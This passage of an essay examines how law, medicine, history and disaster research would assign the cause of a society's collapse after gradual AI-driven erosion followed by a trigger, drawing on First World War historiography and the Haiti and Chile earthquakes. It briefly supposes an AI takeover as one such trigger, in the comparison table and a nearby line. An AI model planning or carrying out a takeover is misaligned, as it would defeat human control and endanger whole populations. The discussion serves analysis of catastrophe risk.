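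The convention also fixes where the chain begins. A doctor who has traced a death to HIV doesn't continue to the unsafe blood transfusion that infected the patient, or to the shortage of money that made the transfusion unsafe. Researchers have no similar agreed stopping point when they explain the collapse of a society. They could trace it to AI disinformation, then to the distrust that made people believe the disinformation, and then to a financial crisis long before the AI was used.

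### Two explanations of the First World War

Historians have no standard form for recording a cause. By 1991, they and others had written about 25,000 books and articles on the causes of the First World War, according to CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade.

Some of the disagreement may come from people explaining different things. *Sex and Death* (1999), by the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, makes this point about the First World War, using a distinction Sterelny drew in 1996. An actual-sequence explanation traces the diplomatic and military moves that led to the war. A robust-process explanation cites the political divisions of Europe, and is meant to show that some such war was very probable whatever the details. Sterelny and Griffiths say the two explanations don't compete. More detail improves an actual-sequence explanation, but it makes a robust-process explanation worse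 because that explanation has to cover many possible wars, and in many of them Edward Grey would not have been Britain's foreign secretary.

Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) argues against the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better. In one of its examples, someone heats water in a sealed glass until the glass cracks. Particular molecules hit the glass where it gave way, but knowing that the water was boiling is more useful, because other molecules would have cracked the glass if those had missed.

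The model society near its tipping point is much like the glass. Someone who explained its collapse by naming the last of its many tiny shocks would be right about the sequence but miss why collapse was almost certain.

A robust explanation claims that something similar would have happened anyway. That claim can be false, and some historians deny it about 1914. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark takes seriously the view that the war was improbable until it happened. If so, it resulted more from short-term shocks than from a long deterioration. In a lecture published as Gresham College's *Sleepwalkers*, he grants that 1914 had longer back stories but dates the immediate causes from 28 June, the day of the Sarajevo assassination. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow goes further in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014), which imagines a world where the archduke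 survived and no world war followed.

This argument depends heavily on how long a dangerous situation lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an event that could start a war. Over thirty years, at least one such event is almost certain (1 − 0.8³⁰ is 99.9%). Over three years, the chance is only 49%, so avoiding the first trigger may well mean avoiding war. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis has to show that society would have stayed fragile long enough for another trigger to become likely, not just that it was fragile when the first one occurred.

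In *Contingency and History*, Sterelny later argued that institutions run by command are an important source of contingency, whereas processes that run through whole populations, within fairly stable institutions, make history more robust. A trigger such as a war or a coup may depend on a few people's orders, while AI erodes society through the choices of millions. This is a reason to expect the erosion to be more predictable than the trigger. But the erosion may also destroy those stable institutions, and then a few people's decisions could matter more.

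The philosopher Alex Broadbent reverses Lewis's test by proposing that one event causes another only if the first would not have happened without the second. Hanssen (2025) uses this proposal in *Applying Alex Broadbent's reverse counterfactual theory* and concludes that Russia's mobilisation was the pivotal cause of Germany's declaration of war, and so of the First World War.

Under the reverse test, perhaps neither the erosion nor the war caused our imaginary collapse. If the society hadn't collapsed, it would probably still have gone through thirty years of erosion. It might also have had the same war and avoided collapse by luck, as 70% of the eroded worlds did. The reverse test helps the objector only if a society that avoided collapse must have avoided the war.

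### Earthquakes and vulnerability

In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 500 people in Chile. The comparison isn't perfect, because Haiti's earthquake was closer to a capital city, but Chile also had much sturdier buildings.

Faas (2016) writes that before the mid-1970s many people regarded disasters as accidents of nature, even though it was increasingly hard to believe that poor countries suffered so much more by bad luck. In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner called in an article for taking the "naturalness" out of natural disasters. They located the cause in people's vulnerability rather than in the hazard, meaning the earthquake, flood or storm. In an accumulative AI catastrophe, vulnerability corresponds to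 the gradual erosion and the hazard to the final trigger.

A common argument for blaming disasters on vulnerability rather than on hazards, repeated in Radix's *Unnatural hazards*, is that a hazard only sometimes leads to disaster, and vulnerability makes the difference. The same argument works in reverse. A town of badly built houses can stand for two centuries without an earthquake, and if one then destroys it, the earthquake made the difference. The comparison between Haiti and Chile shows that vulnerability matters a great deal, but it can't show that the earthquake wasn't a cause.

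A better reason to focus on vulnerability is that people can enforce building codes but can't stop earthquakes. Blaming the earthquake also gives politicians an excuse. PreventionWeb's *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural* criticizes them and others for shifting responsibility for failures of development onto freak natural events.

But people can stop wars, so this reason for setting the trigger aside mostly doesn't apply when the trigger is a war or a takeover. A pandemic is somewhere in between, because nobody can stop viruses from evolving, but governments can make it less likely that one spreads from a farm or a laboratory.

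The approach has critics within disaster research too. *Vulnerability, “innocent” disasters and the imperative of cultural understanding* accepts that disasters come from a hazard striking a vulnerable population, but warns that "vulnerability" is losing its meaning as people use the word without reference to the political and economic processes that create some vulnerability. The paper also calls some disasters relatively "innocent", because people live in exposed places to make a living. A farmer may know that a volcano is dangerous and still choose to farm its slopes because the soil is good.

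Some reliance on AI would be innocent in this sense. A hospital that adopts an AI system because it saves patients' lives may become more exposed to a power cut, but the patients might think the risk worth taking. It would be misleading to group this with a government's use of AI to silence its critics. We also risk making the accumulative hypothesis true by definition. If "erosion" means whatever made a society collapse, we learn nothing by saying that erosion caused a collapse.

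### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each field's usual rule to an eroded society that collapses after a trigger. The society would have survived if either the erosion or the trigger had been absent.

| | War | Natural pandemic | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | The war, if its leaders knowingly aimed at the collapse | The erosion, unless the pandemic was extraordinary | The takeover, if an AI system's plan counts as deliberate |
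| **Medicine** | The war, if we treat it as violence | The erosion | The takeover, if we treat it as violence |
| **History** | The erosion if another trigger would have followed, otherwise the war | The erosion if another trigger would have followed, otherwise the pandemic | The erosion if another trigger would have followed, otherwise the takeover |
| **Disaster research** | The erosion, but with less reason to ignore the war | The erosion | The erosion, but with less reason to ignore the takeover |

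The objection is strongest when the trigger is deliberate violence and weakest when it is a natural pandemic. But even if a lawyer would blame the war, that doesn't show that the collapse belongs under the decisive hypothesis. Under the fragile-victim rule, the lawyer would still blame the war if the attack had been far too small to destroy a healthy society, and the erosion's probability of necessity would still be 98%.

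### Causing a catastrophe and being to blame for it

Part of the objection's appeal may come from confusing causation with blame. If one country launches an unprovoked war and billions of people die, the aggressor can be entirely to blame for starting the war even if most of the victims would have lived had their governments still been able to work together. Saying that social media or unemployment caused their deaths therefore needn't excuse the aggressor, though it seems almost indecent because it sounds like an excuse.

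Honoré points out that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. A burglar who cuts himself on a window he is breaking cannot reasonably expect compensation from the owner. Causing harm and being responsible for it can also be separate when AI harms accumulate. Millions of people could weaken society by adopting useful products without anyone doing anything wrong. A company that recklessly released a dangerous system would deserve blame even if, by luck, the system never hurt anybody.

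Blame can also be shared without being equal. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *The war to end all war* (2014), Clark writes that there is no smoking gun in the story of 1914, or rather that every major character is holding one. Explaining how each of them contributed does not show that they all behaved equally badly.

### Whether the choice is only a matter of interest

A sceptic might say that people in each field choose the cause that suits their purpose. Lawyers want someone to pay, health officials want comparable statistics, and disaster researchers want better buildings. In Hart and Honoré's example, a farmer blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames it on the government's failure to keep reserves.

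Some legal theorists have drawn a similar conclusion. *Causation in the law* (Wright 2001) describes "causal minimalists" who would replace much of the talk of causes with direct appeals to social policy, or keep it only as useful rhetoric. Honoré discusses a case that makes this view tempting, in which a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then gives the wrong treatment. Critics think asking whether the treatment was "abnormal" enough to break the causal chain is a roundabout way of deciding whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of its mistakes.

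Hart and Honoré disagreed, and thought the difference between a cause and a mere condition was often a matter of fact, which courts take from ordinary life (Lipton 1992, *Causation Outside the Law*). They thought people pick out as causes what is abnormal and what someone chose. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both principles in experimental psychology. This is good evidence that lawyers didn't just invent them. But it doesn't show that the difference is a matter of fact, since people could agree about which cause to pick because they share interests.

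What counts as abnormal also depends on what it is compared with, so two people can apply Hart and Honoré's principle correctly and still disagree about the cause. Someone who has lived in an eroded society for thirty years will find the war abnormal, while someone from a healthy society, which gets through shocks of that size, will find the erosion abnormal.

The sceptic is therefore right that no fact makes the war "the" cause when the war and the erosion were both necessary. This undermines the objector's fourth premise, which needs such a fact. It also gives no support to a defender who calls the erosion the "real" cause.

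People's interests affect which cause they pick, but can't make a barometer a cause of rain. Once people have said what they want to know, the answer depends on facts that are the same whoever is asking, such as whether another war would have followed or whether a healthy society would have recovered.

The judge Richard Posner suggested that the law should place responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. His suggestion shows how the choice of a cause can depend on both an interest and the facts. In the earlier war example, halving the chance of war would cut the eroded world's risk of a terminal war from 6% to 3%, while restoring society's resilience, with war just as likely, would cut it to 0.1%. Restoring resilience would therefore remove nearly twice as much risk, and would be the better use of money unless it cost about twice as much or more. If it cost ten times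 as much, a government that could afford only one should work on preventing war, even if it was convinced that the erosion was the real cause.
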